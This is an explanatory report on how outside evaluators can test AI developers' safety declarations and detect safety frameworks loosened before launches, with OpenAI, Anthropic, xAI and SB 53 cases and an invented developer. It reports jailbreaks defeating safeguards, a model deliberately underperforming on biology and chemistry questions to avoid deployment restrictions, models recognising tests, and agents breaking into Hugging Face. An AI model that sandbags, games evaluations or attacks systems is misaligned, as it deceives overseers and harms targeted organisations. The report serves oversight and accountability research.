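Before looking at any evidence, the evaluator should write down what finding would make each claim in the declaration false. If she can't think of one, her report should list the claim as untestable, because calling it a pass would mislead readers.

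### Getting the evidence and repeating the tests

A summary that Larkmoor prepares for the evaluator is just another declaration. She should choose the records herself and take them from the system that created them, either through a read-only account or by watching an engineer retrieve them. Comparing records that different people keep for different purposes also helps. Someone who deletes an embarrassing test run from the log may forget that it also appears on the cloud provider's bill.

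A Google release in February 2026 shows why the version matters. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* reports that Google updated Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model, and that it scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework requires new evaluations after a material increase in performance. A spokesperson said the existing evaluations applied because Deep Think ran on the older model, and later added that Google had done further safety evaluations. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on it. She writes for the Midas Project, a watchdog group that campaigns on this subject, and her inference may be wrong. An evaluator able to compare the file fingerprints could settle the question in minutes.

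Next, the evaluator recalculates the reported figure from the raw answers, which takes little work, and repeats some of the tests. Because repeating tests takes much more work, she should give priority to results close to a limit. xAI, the developer of the Grok models, set a rule against deploying a model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. Gallagher reports that it later released a model that scored 49%. If such a test had 1,000 questions, chance alone could move the score by about three percentage points in either direction, so a second run might well put the same model over the limit. The evaluator should also repeat a few randomly chosen tests so that the developer doesn't learn which results go unchecked.

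The outcome of a repeated test can depend on who runs it. This matters greatly for Larkmoor's rule about 100 hours of attack, because a safeguard could survive 100 hours with one team and fail after about 10 with another. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report for a coding model, describes 1,375 hours of attacks on one of the model's safeguards. The testers found six complete "universal jailbreaks", which are ways of getting past a safeguard for a whole range of forbidden requests, or about one every 229 hours. The UK AI Security Institute developed one in about 10 hours. The two efforts used different versions of the model and different measures of success, so the comparison is rough, but OpenAI also observed that its more skilled groups succeeded faster.

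Finally, the evaluator reports what she could not check and how much it could matter. OpenAI disclosed in the same report that technical problems had limited it to 34 of the 40 challenges in a hacking test, and that the model scored 90% on those. Its score on the full test would have been between 76.5%, if it failed all six missing challenges, and 91.5%, if it passed them all. The higher figure matters more in a safety case, and readers can calculate it only because OpenAI stated what was missing.

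### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

There was also a dispute over whether OpenAI had followed its own framework with the same model. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on February 5, 2026, and it was the first launch the company treated as "High" in cybersecurity. A table in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists what each rating requires. For High cybersecurity, the safeguards column includes protections against misalignment (a model acting against its developer's intentions) when the company uses the model internally on a large scale. That column attaches no other condition, but the risk column beside it mentions models that also have "long-range autonomy", the ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction.

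The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without the misalignment safeguards and had therefore broken SB 53, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which makes published frameworks binding. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). It argued that the safeguards were necessary only for a model with both High cybersecurity capability and long-range autonomy, and that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked the autonomy. It also called its framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it would clarify the meaning in future versions.

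The argument becomes easier to follow when split into three claims.

- *OpenAI had safeguards that met the High standard for misalignment.* OpenAI came close to conceding that it did not. Its system card explains that it monitored internal use only after the fact, and that this would not prevent harm well enough to satisfy a formal safeguards report.
- *The framework required those safeguards only for a model with long-range autonomy.* Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, said the text did not look ambiguous to him. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an analysis from before the dispute, read the table in the same way as the Midas Project but added the word "probably". The plain reading favours the Midas Project, though the wording had left some doubt before anyone had a case to win.
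- *The model lacked long-range autonomy.* OpenAI admitted that it had no robust test for this and relied on substitutes.

The system card's evidence on autonomy is mixed. The model failed every challenge in an outside test of long, multi-stage attacks, which supports OpenAI. But OpenAI also wrote that the model's performance in simulated networks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy", and a US government institute saw it make progress over tens of hours. OpenAI had rated the model High in cybersecurity because it could not rule out the capability. The same caution about autonomy would have made the safeguards necessary even on its own reading.

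Under OpenAI's interpretation, the rule depended on a condition that had no agreed test, so outsiders could not prove that the company had broken it. A testable rule would name the condition, the test and what happens if the result is unclear. Such a rule might read, "These safeguards apply to every model rated High in cybersecurity before more than 50 employees use it, unless the model fails all 20 of the listed eight-hour tasks." The numbers are invented and may be badly chosen, but an evaluator could check whether the company had kept to them.

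Nobody with authority has publicly resolved the dispute. The California attorney general's office told Nolan it could not confirm or deny an investigation. The argument returned in July, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. In *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models...* (Nolan, 2026), the head of the Midas Project said the models involved clearly had long-range autonomy. Those models were newer than GPT-5.3-Codex, so their conduct does not prove what it could do in February.

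The July incident also raised a question about the wording of OpenAI's framework, which defines its highest rating, "Critical", partly as the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended systems. The head of the Midas Project thought the models had crossed that threshold but acknowledged that the wording might require a more severe type of flaw than the ones the agents used.

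A numerical limit doesn't prevent this kind of argument either. One week after xAI published its 50% limit on lying, it released a coding model that scored 71.9% and said the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. Anyone could see that the score was above the limit, but xAI still decided which models the limit covered. The evaluator therefore also needs to test a developer's claim that a rule does not apply to a model.

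### Where the law accepts a declaration

The European Union's AI Act lets many companies declare their own compliance. This route, called internal control, covers "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that sorts job applications, but not frontier models as such. The provider checks that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements, examines its own technical documents against them, and confirms that its design process and later monitoring match the documents. It then signs a declaration of conformity and puts a CE mark on the product. For most of the high-risk uses the Act lists, no outside body has to check the system first. The main exception is biometric systems, which need an outside check unless the provider has applied official technical standards.

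There is a reasonable case for letting providers declare their own compliance, because outside assessors are scarce and requiring one for every hiring tool would cause long delays. The authorities can still inspect a product later and ask for the documents, which the provider must keep for ten years. Self-declaration works best when a detailed standard specifies what to test, since two honest companies should then reach the same result, but there are few such standards for frontier safety.

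The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) relies on developers' declarations about their frontier models. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework, comply with it and follow the law's rules for changing it. When it deploys a new frontier model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and how far outside evaluators were involved. A developer can truthfully report that no outside evaluators were involved.

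The law forbids large developers to make materially false or misleading statements about their compliance, except for statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. Vague wording broadens this exception, because a company can more easily defend a statement as reasonable if a rule in its framework has two possible readings. The exception applies only to statements, so a company that misread its framework in good faith could still have broken the separate duty to comply with it. A court would have to decide which reading was correct.

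Under California's SB 53, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, and private individuals can't sue over noncompliance, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). But the attorney general must first learn of a violation, and Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance and depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required yearly outside audits, but the governor vetoed it. SB 53 left the audits out, as the law firm ZwillGen notes, though Illinois has since made them compulsory.

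SB 53 lets a developer remove trade secrets and security details from the documents it publishes, but the developer must describe and justify what it removed and keep the full text for five years. An evaluator should ask for the full text first.

In November 2026 the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, published *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report on putting SB 53 into effect. It describes the law as a bargain in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies gain the power to verify it. The report calls the law a critical first step whose main purpose is to produce evidence for later policy, and concludes that California needs to strengthen its system for evaluation and assessment. This view is more favourable than that of Americans for Responsible Innovation, but both find the law's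 provision for verification weaker than its provision for trust. Some of the Carnegie report's contributors, who know the subject well, have since taken jobs at Anthropic, OpenAI and the state office that receives companies' reports under the law, so not all of them are outsiders.

Eight days later, California's expert panel made recommendations that would go further. Random Lengths News reports that the panel wants independent testing and verification at every stage of training, development and deployment.

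### When nobody checks

New York City's law on hiring software gives some idea of what happens when companies have a duty but little supervision. Since July 2023, employers who use automated tools to choose among candidates have had to get a yearly "bias audit" from an independent auditor and publish the results. The auditor calculates an impact ratio, the rate at which a tool selects people from one group divided by the rate for the most-selected group. If a tool selects 30% of women and 50% of men, the ratio for women is 0.6.

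Employers published only 19 audits linked to the law in its first six months, according to a count cited in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024). That is very few for a city with so many employers, but it doesn't show how many broke the law, because each employer decides for itself whether the law covers its software. An employer that published no audit may have stopped using such tools, decided that its tools weren't covered, or ignored the law, and outsiders can't tell which.

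Even an employer that hired an auditor could not be sure what the audit would involve. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules did not specify whether the audit should cover the software alone or the whole hiring process, how the auditor should gain access, what evidence to collect or how to interpret it, so auditors decided these things themselves. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), which draws on audits performed under the law, added governance and risk assessment to the required statistics, but an auditor who did only the minimum would also have complied. Readers therefore can't compare two audits unless they know what each one covered.

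No one supervised compliance with the White House commitments. Wang and colleagues scored the 16 companies on 30 questions, using public evidence up to the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83% and Apple lowest with 13%, although Apple had signed only in July 2024. Eleven companies scored zero for protecting model weights.

These scores measure what companies disclosed, which may differ from what they did. The researchers gave a zero whenever they found no public evidence, so a company with excellent security that it prefers not to describe could score zero. They also gave 14 companies full marks for labelling AI-made images and sound, in many cases because the company made no models that produce them. An evaluator should record "does not apply" separately from a pass, and "no evidence" separately from a failure, because they call for different follow-up.

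The study also shows why reported figures are worth recalculating. It gives the average score for protecting model weights as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another. Each company's score came from three questions. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero and the other five scored at most two out of three, so the average can't exceed five times 66.7% divided by 16, or 20.8%. The 22.9% figure must therefore be wrong, while 17% is consistent with these scores. The error doesn't affect the paper's conclusion, and finding it required no special access.

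### How many records to sample

Some claims cover thousands of cases. Suppose Larkmoor's framework requires written approval every time an employee runs a model without its safeguards, and Larkmoor declares that its staff always got this approval. The logs contain 6,000 such runs. The evaluator cannot investigate them all, so she chooses some at random.

If a share v of the runs violated the rule, the chance that a random sample of n runs contains no violation is (1 − v)^n. An evaluator who wants a 95% chance of seeing at least one violation needs this to be at most 5%. That requires a sample of at least 59 runs if v is 5%, and at least 299 if v is 1%. Dividing three by v gives nearly the same answers without a calculator.

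This assumes she recognises every violation she looks at. If she recognises only 70%, perhaps because some approvals are convincing forgeries, she needs a larger sample.

| Share of cases that violate the rule | Sample needed if she recognises every violation | Sample needed if she recognises 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 85 |
| 1% | 299 | 427 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,279 |

Finding no violations in a sample of 59 runs doesn't mean that Larkmoor never broke the rule. If 1% of all runs were violations, the evaluator would have had only a 45% chance of seeing one. Her report should state that violations probably make up less than 5% of runs, and leave readers to decide whether this is good enough. It may be if the violation is a missing signature, but if employees were secretly running an unsafeguarded biology model, 1% of 6,000 runs would be 60 incidents.

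Random sampling works for approvals, reviews and log entries, which are numerous and similar. But a developer may make only four major release decisions in a year, so the evaluator should examine all of them. She should also examine the situations in which a violation would be most tempting, such as the week before a launch, and report those results separately because they do not represent the whole year.

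### What a clearance is worth

Evaluators sometimes clear false declarations and flag true ones. In this invented example, developers make 1,000 declarations, of which 200 (20%) are false. That is not an extreme assumption, since 29% of the pollution readings in Gujarat's old audit system falsely showed compliance. The evaluator catches 70% of the false declarations and wrongly flags 5% of the true ones.

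Suppose an evaluator tests 1,000 declarations of compliance, 200 of which are false. She catches 140 of the false declarations and misses 60. She also wrongly flags 40 of the 800 true ones and clears the other 760. About 7% of the 820 declarations she clears are false, compared with 20% of all declarations before testing. About 22% of the 180 she flags are true.

| Change to the example | False declarations among those cleared | True declarations among those flagged |
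|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 22% |
| She catches 90% of false declarations | 3% | 18% |
| She catches 40% of false declarations | 14% | 33% |
| Half of all declarations are false | 24% | 7% |
| Only 5% of all declarations are false | 2% | 58% |

A clearance from the same evaluator, working equally well, can be wrong 2% or 24% of the time, depending mostly on how honest and careful the developers were before she arrived. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* explains that the EU's rules for auditing large online platforms separate these sources of error. Inherent risk is the chance that something goes wrong in the first place, control risk is the chance that the company's own checks miss it, and detection risk is the chance that the auditor misses it too. In the example, inherent and control risk together produce the 20%, and detection risk is 30%.

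The bottom row shows why a flag should lead to a discussion with the developer before anything more serious. When nearly all developers are honest, most of the evaluator's flags will be wrong even if she rarely flags a true declaration.

Nobody knows the real figures for AI, though back-checks of cleared cases could supply them over time. Until then, a statement that an evaluator has "verified" a declaration gives readers much less information than it seems to.

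### Models that recognise a test

The calculations so far assume that the model behaves in a test as it does elsewhere. OpenAI's framework calls the alternative sandbagging, which means responding to an evaluation in a way that differs significantly from performance under real conditions. The model might give wrong answers about biology to seem less capable, or behave unusually well because it has recognised that it is being tested.

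The GPT-5.3-Codex system card reports that Apollo Research found the model sometimes underperformed on questions about subjects like biology and chemistry, even when nothing in the instructions gave it a reason to. In some cases, its written reasoning mentioned avoiding restrictions on its deployment. Apollo also found that the model's rate of covert deception was low overall. These results justify caution about test scores but do not show that most of them are wrong.

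A pass is weaker evidence of safety when dangerous models can recognise the test. In the earlier example, 20% of declarations are false, so if each one declares a model safe, 20% of the models are dangerous. If a dangerous model recognises the test half the time, and then passes as often as a safe one (95%), the evaluator catches 37.5% of dangerous models instead of 70%. About 14% of the models she clears are then dangerous, up from 7%. If dangerous models always recognise the test, the figure is 20%, the same as without testing.

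A bad result remains much more informative than a good one when a model may suspect it is being tested. A model that writes a working laboratory protocol has shown that it can, whatever it believed about the situation, but one that doesn't may be either unable to or holding back. A failed safety test is harder to interpret, since the model might have misbehaved only because it thought the situation wasn't real. The failure still gives the evaluator something specific to investigate.

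Evaluators can build tests from ordinary work, so that a model is less likely to recognise them, and compare the results with logs of normal use. They can also read the model's reasoning for signs that it suspects a test, although a model can recognise one without writing so. OpenAI's framework calls for methods that overcome sandbagging or, failing that, a cautious upper estimate of the model's ability. Similarly, when OpenAI uses biology tests to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, it counts a refusal as a correct answer because the model might have known the answer.

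If the March model solves 31% of Larkmoor's biology tasks with the tools on, the evaluator can report that it is able to solve at least 31%, which is true even if the model was holding back. She can be less confident that it would stay under a limit of 40%.

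## Detecting safety rules that were changed to fit the product

If a developer changes its safety rules before declaring that it complies with them, as Larkmoor did before its June launch, a test of that declaration will find nothing wrong. California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published frameworks but lets them rewrite those frameworks. An evaluator therefore has to examine the history of the rules as well as the current text.

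### Six kinds of change

A higher number is the easiest change to notice, but developers can get the same effect in other ways. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework Version 2* (2025) both list past changes and contain examples of all six kinds.

| Kind of change | Real example | What the evaluator asks |
|---|---|---|
| Raised threshold | In October 2024 Anthropic extended the interval between full rounds of testing from three months to six | Had the developer already missed the old limit? |
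| Redefined term | In July 2026 Anthropic ruled out one reading of "dramatic acceleration" in AI research | Which models would count under the old meaning? |
| New exception | In April 2025 OpenAI allowed itself to adjust its safeguards if a rival released a dangerous model with weaker ones | Who decides that the exception applies? |
| Duty turned into discretion | In February 2026 Anthropic replaced some required safeguards with goals and recommendations | What happens if the company misses the goal? |
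| Deleted commitment | In April 2025 OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a severe danger | Does another document cover it now? |
| Changed test | In October 2024 Anthropic replaced tests specified in advance with a written case that a model was far enough from a threshold | Would the same model have failed the old test? |

None of these changes is wrong in itself, and one revision can loosen some rules while tightening others. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* says the 2025 version addresses the danger of a misaligned model inside the company much better than the previous version did, but that its sections on safeguards are too vague to be much of a commitment.

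### Keeping a copy that nobody can alter

A developer can replace the safety rules on its website at any time, so an outside party, such as a regulator or a university library, should save each version on the day it appears.

A cryptographic fingerprint, or hash, lets anyone check later whether a saved copy still matches the original. A common method, SHA-256, turns a text of any length into a code of 64 characters. The code for "hello" begins 2cf24dba, but the code for "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Changing 50% to 60% in a 100-page policy would alter the code just as thoroughly. There are about 10^77 possible codes, so nobody has a practical way to write a different policy with the same code.

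On the day of publication, the archive sends the document's fingerprint to a timestamping service, which adds the date and time and signs the result digitally. Without this step, Larkmoor could write a new text tonight, compute its fingerprint and claim that both are from January. If Larkmoor later produces a different "January version", its fingerprint won't match the signed one. A match proves that the text existed by that date and that nobody has altered it since, but not that Larkmoor obeyed it. The archive also has to keep the full document, because a mismatch doesn't show which words changed.

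Developers can also deposit fingerprints of confidential rules. If the secret part of a rule is short, they should add a long random string to the text before computing the fingerprint. Otherwise, an outsider who knows that the text reads "The limit is X%" could compute the fingerprint for every whole number from 0 to 100 and see which one matches.

ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks companies' policy pages, shows copies of OpenAI's safety page from June 2 and August 19, 2026, each with its date and a 64-character code. Most of the changes were to layout, but the page also featured a newer post on pacing model development in place of the April 2025 Preparedness Framework. Software can detect such a change within hours, but a person has to decide whether it matters.

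The Midas Project, which made the complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex, also tracks changes to AI companies' policies. In March 2025 it noticed that Anthropic had removed its voluntary commitments to the Biden White House from its website. Anthropic replied that it still stood by them. An outside group can notice that a text has been removed, but it usually can't see the drafts or test results that might explain why.

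### A 55% score and a new exception

A year later in this invented case, Larkmoor is about to release another model. Its framework limits how well a model may perform on a set of network attacks, measured with the model's safeguards off.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 10 | Version 4 of the framework takes effect: no release if the model solves more than 50% of the attacks |
| February 1 | Training begins |
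| April 3 | The finished model solves 55% |
| April 17 | Larkmoor publishes Version 5, which exempts "dangers already present in other developers' models" |
| April 24 | Larkmoor releases the model and declares that it complied with its framework |

The limit is still 50%, so someone who checks only the number will see no change. Comparison software marks the new sentence, but it helps less after a complete rewrite, when it marks nearly everything. The evaluator then has to list every duty in the old text and look for each one in the new. Anthropic (2026) publishes marked-up comparisons for several of its revisions, but its list has none for the February 2026 rewrite, where readers would need one most.

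Next she compares the date of the change with the release calendar and with the results Larkmoor had at the time. Timing alone is weak evidence when a company releases models often. If a developer has eight launches a year, at least two weeks apart, the two-week periods before them cover 112 days, so about 31% of policy changes would fall in one by chance. The chance that three changes in a row would all do so is about 3%. The date of the score is more informative. Larkmoor's editing history shows that a launch manager first drafted the exception on April 5, two days after the test. A draft from February would have been much less suspicious, even if Larkmoor had still published it in April.

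The evaluator asks who approved the exception and why. The chief executive approved it after telling the head of safety but not asking her opinion. The recorded reason is that a competitor's model can already carry out these attacks, so the evaluator tests that claim. The competitor reported a score of 57% with safeguards off, but its public product solves only 9% because the safeguards block most attempts. Larkmoor's product solves 30% with its safeguards on, so attackers would get more help from it than they can get from the competitor today.

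Finally, she judges the model under both versions. If Larkmoor had also changed the test, she would need the old tasks and scoring software, which is a reason to archive them along with the rules.

| Result under the old version | Result under the new version | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | Pass | The release did not depend on the change |
| Fail | Pass | The release depended on the change, so the reasons for it need close examination |
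| Pass | Fail | Larkmoor tightened its rules and then broke them |
| Fail | Fail | The change is not an excuse |

Larkmoor's model fails Version 4. It passes Version 5 if "present" refers to the competitor's model with its safeguards off, but fails if the word refers to what the competitor's customers can obtain. The evaluator should report all three results and the dates, because saying only that the model "complies with the current framework" would hide them.

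The exception has some logic, because Larkmoor prevents little harm by holding its model back if attackers can already get the same help elsewhere. But the exception has no end date, so Larkmoor could keep selling the model after the competitor had fixed its own. If the competitor adopts the same exception, each company can cite the other's model as its reason for not fixing anything.

### OpenAI's clause on rival releases

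OpenAI adopted a more careful version of this exception in April 2025. Its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) had allowed it to release only models it rated "medium" risk or lower after safeguards. The 2025 version allows it to release a model with "High" capability if safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm. It also lets OpenAI adjust those safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous system without comparable protection.

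OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presents the clause as a response to changes among frontier developers. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that the rival has released such a system. It must also judge that the adjustment won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. These conditions would have stopped Larkmoor, whose product gave attackers more help than its competitor's. But the last condition is easy to meet if the rival has hardly any safeguards, and the clause's strictness then depends largely on OpenAI's own judgement of the overall risk. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism.

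OpenAI's safety rules include a clause on rivals' models, with conditions about public notice and stronger protection. Rivals' models can also affect a decision less noticeably, because OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group considers the "baseline risk from other deployments" when it decides whether safeguards are sufficient. Those conditions appear only in the clause. An evaluator should therefore check both whether OpenAI formally used the clause and how much rivals' models influenced an ordinary approval.

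OpenAI released o3, a reasoning model, the day after publishing the revision. OpenAI judged o3 to be below the High threshold in every category, so the model did not need the exception. The timing therefore does not suggest that OpenAI wrote the exception for o3.

The same revision removed persuasion from the dangers OpenAI tracks. OpenAI said persuasion did not meet its definition of severe harm, which is thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It said it would handle the risk through its other policies, including limits on political campaigning with its products. thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, agreed that many problems of persuasion need a response from society, but did not accept this as a reason to drop the category. OpenAI had rated several earlier models "medium" for persuasion, which the old rule allowed, so the deletion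 did not lift a ban on any of them, but it would matter for a future model with a higher rating.

Briefly's *OpenAI just gave itself wiggle room on safety* quotes a complaint that OpenAI's list of changes omitted the end of required tests on fine-tuned models, which are models trained further for a particular purpose. The 2023 text committed OpenAI to testing versions fine-tuned for each kind of misuse. The 2025 text gives fine-tuning as an example of what to do if OpenAI plans to release a model's weights. The list describes the new testing rules as providing "more detail", which is accurate but omits that one requirement became narrower. An evaluator can use a developer's changelog as a guide, but she still has to compare the old and new texts.

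### Two changes at Anthropic

On May 14, 2025, Anthropic changed a footnote about which thieves its ASL-3 Security Standard had to stop. Anthropic requires this standard for models capable enough that their theft would be especially dangerous. The earlier footnote excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning employees who use advanced methods and work for a foreign government. The new version excludes all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones.

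Anthropic called this a minor revision. It argued that the biological and chemical danger it had in mind requires many people to have an unguarded model, which is more likely to result from a universal jailbreak than from theft. It added that few employees could steal a model, so they do not change the risk much. This argument is reasonable if the thief keeps the model, but weaker if the thief publishes the weights, because many people would then have an unguarded model.

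Eight days after the change, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3 protections. An evaluator should check whether Anthropic's security that day would have met the earlier standard. If it would have, the new footnote made no difference to the release. If not, she should ask what Anthropic had learned about insiders since it wrote that standard.

The February 2026 rewrite was much larger. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, call it the policy's most significant update yet. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic publicly committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risks below acceptable levels. In the new policy, Anthropic lists the safeguards it thinks the whole industry should adopt but says it cannot commit to following them unilaterally.

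Anthropic argues that if one developer pauses while others continue with weak safeguards, the careless developers set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. It acknowledges that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thinks it likely enough to prepare for. Careless rivals were already conceivable in 2023, when Anthropic first published its policy, so an evaluator would want to know why the company changed its estimate of how likely this situation is.

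Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving a model capable of largely automating AI research. One is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, and the promise lasts only while Anthropic thinks it has a significant lead. The other is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for safety. If a careless competitor is close behind, Anthropic doesn't promise to delay but says it would "strongly consider" it, whereas the old pledge would have applied in that case too.

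The timing of the release is a reason to ask whether Anthropic rewrote its policy to fit its product, but it doesn't settle the question. On February 10, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating entry-level AI research, but admitted that this was increasingly difficult to rule out. Crossing the threshold would have required Anthropic to show how it had dealt with the risk of a model pursuing its own goals. But Anthropic published a sabotage risk report for Opus 4.6 that same day, so it is not clear that the old policy would have blocked the model.

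thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, says that Anthropic had changed its requirements "somewhat when inconvenient" and was now basically giving up on hard commitments. Anthropic did add new duties. It must publish a risk report every three to six months, and if a comparison with competitors plays a major role in a decision to proceed, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the board, must both approve the report.

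The new policy also makes changes harder to detect. It calls for a "strong argument" that the risk is low instead of listing required safeguards for future models. Anthropic's standard for a strong argument could loosen without anyone editing the policy. An evaluator would also need to archive the risk reports and check whether Anthropic accepts weaker evidence from one report to the next.

### OpenAI's rewrite after the Hugging Face attack

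In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave two reasons for tightening safeguards: the attack on Hugging Face and preliminary evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" rating for cybersecurity. OpenAI also began rewriting the Preparedness Framework. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, the company said this was because its models were approaching or crossing thresholds that largely dated from 2023.

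Much of what OpenAI did at the time was costly, so it is hard to dismiss as a change to fit the product. It paused some training for two weeks. It also built a monitoring system designed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the monitoring adds about 20% to computing costs.

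The old text still matters because it required OpenAI, in this situation, to halt further development until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. In 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on September 1, confirmed that Astra met the Critical threshold and required stronger safeguards during development and before release.

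An evaluator applying the two-version test would need to know when OpenAI specified its Critical standard and what work on Astra continued before then. The company had paused a significant number of Astra workloads, but others may have continued. If a later version of the framework allows development to continue under stricter controls, she should also judge the summer's work under the 2025 version.

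On September 28, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* set out training guidelines and said the company was still working on a framework to codify them. Until OpenAI writes such practices into a binding document, it can drop them without making a change that outsiders could detect.

### California's duty to explain changes

California's SB 53 addresses part of this problem. A large developer must review its safety framework at least once a year. If it makes a material modification, it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. The framework must also describe how the developer reviews and updates it, including any criteria that trigger an update.

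A public justification gives an evaluator something to test, and a deliberately false one could break the law's ban on misleading statements. But the developer can change its rules first and then has 30 days to publish the change. Larkmoor could adopt its exception on April 17, release the model on April 24 and publish its justification on May 17. Nobody outside the company has to agree with the justification. The law also doesn't define "material", so Larkmoor would be the first to decide whether a new footnote qualifies.

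The duty covers the framework that a company publishes to satisfy the law, which may not be its best-known one. OpenAI's framework under SB 53 is its *Frontier Governance Framework*, not the Preparedness Framework. When announcing the former in May, OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach, including practices that go beyond current legal requirements. Anthropic also addresses SB 53 in a separate document. A company could therefore weaken a voluntary practice without having to justify the change to California, unless its legal document contained the same practice. Evaluators should archive both documents and record which one makes each promise binding.

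### How to tell learning from loosening

Developers have a strong case for revising their rules. Anthropic found that tests specified in advance could miss new dangers or set off alarms too early. OpenAI's 2023 framework barely covered models acting against the company from within, and a rule against all changes would have preserved that gap. Both companies have called their frameworks living documents, so readers had fair warning that they would change.

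An evaluator can start by asking what the developer knows now that it did not know when it wrote the old rule. New evidence about how hard Larkmoor's tasks are would be a reason to change it, but an approaching launch date would not. She should also look for signs that the developer would have made the same change after a good result, such as an early draft or the same finding applied elsewhere to the company's disadvantage. For example, a developer that finds a test too noisy to fail a model should also stop using that test to pass models.

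An evaluator can also check whether a change is larger than the reason for it. In 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline. Its new policy set the interval at six months. The company explained that short deadlines led to rushed, lower-quality testing, which is a plausible lesson from a year's experience. A one-week grace period would have excused the missed deadline, but it would not have fixed the rushing. To judge whether doubling the interval was justified, an evaluator would check whether later tests were more thorough.

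A redefinition can be honest and still make a threshold harder to reach. Anthropic has clarified its rule on automated AI research twice since February 2026. The rule covers AI that dramatically accelerates AI progress. In April the company said it meant doubling the overall rate of progress, not researchers' productivity. In July it added that the threshold would not be crossed if AI tools had greatly sped up research but the overall pace was constant or slowing.

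For example, suppose progress without AI tools falls to 40% of its earlier pace because other sources of improvement are running out, while the tools make research 2.5 times as fast. The overall pace is then 0.4 × 2.5 = 1, the same as before, so the threshold is not crossed. Anthropic uses this definition because it wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, which a steady pace does not show. But crossing the threshold can trigger a compulsory outside review, so an evaluator should report the result under each definition.

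Finally, she should ask what now protects people from the danger the old rule addressed. A developer that deletes a test because it has a better one can name the replacement. Larkmoor's exception comes with no replacement, since nothing in Version 5 reduces the harm its model could do.

### Notice, approval and older rules

One remedy is to make developers announce a looser rule before it takes effect. Anthropic's policy already requires publication by the effective date, but it allows same-day notice. With a 60-day notice period, Larkmoor's April 17 exception would have started on June 16, almost eight weeks after the planned launch. Outsiders would have had time to test the claim about the competitor. A developer that expected a bad result, perhaps after testing an unfinished version of the model, could still give notice early. Stricter rules should take effect immediately because delaying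 them has no benefit.

An outside approver could reject a poorly justified rule change even if the developer gave early notice of it. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. That is better than letting a launch manager decide, but it keeps the decision within the company's own governance. An outside approver would need time, technical knowledge and a standard to apply. It should not later audit the developer under the rules it approved, because it would be checking its own work.

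A third possibility is to hold each model to the rules in force when its training began. On February 1, Larkmoor did not yet know the model's score, so it could not have written Version 4 to fit the result, and the release would have failed. But it can be hard to decide when training began, since developers often build a new model by training an older one further. A developer could also start a training run only to lock in lenient rules before tightening them. And old rules may not cover dangers that researchers have discovered since.

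Another option is to require the developer to meet the stricter of the two versions on each point, unless an outside body grants and publishes an exemption. This would keep new protections and stop most last-minute loosening. The exemption would allow a sound model to be deployed when the old rule turned out to be mistaken. Of the options here, this one fits the Larkmoor case best, although a law or contract would have to give the outside body that role.

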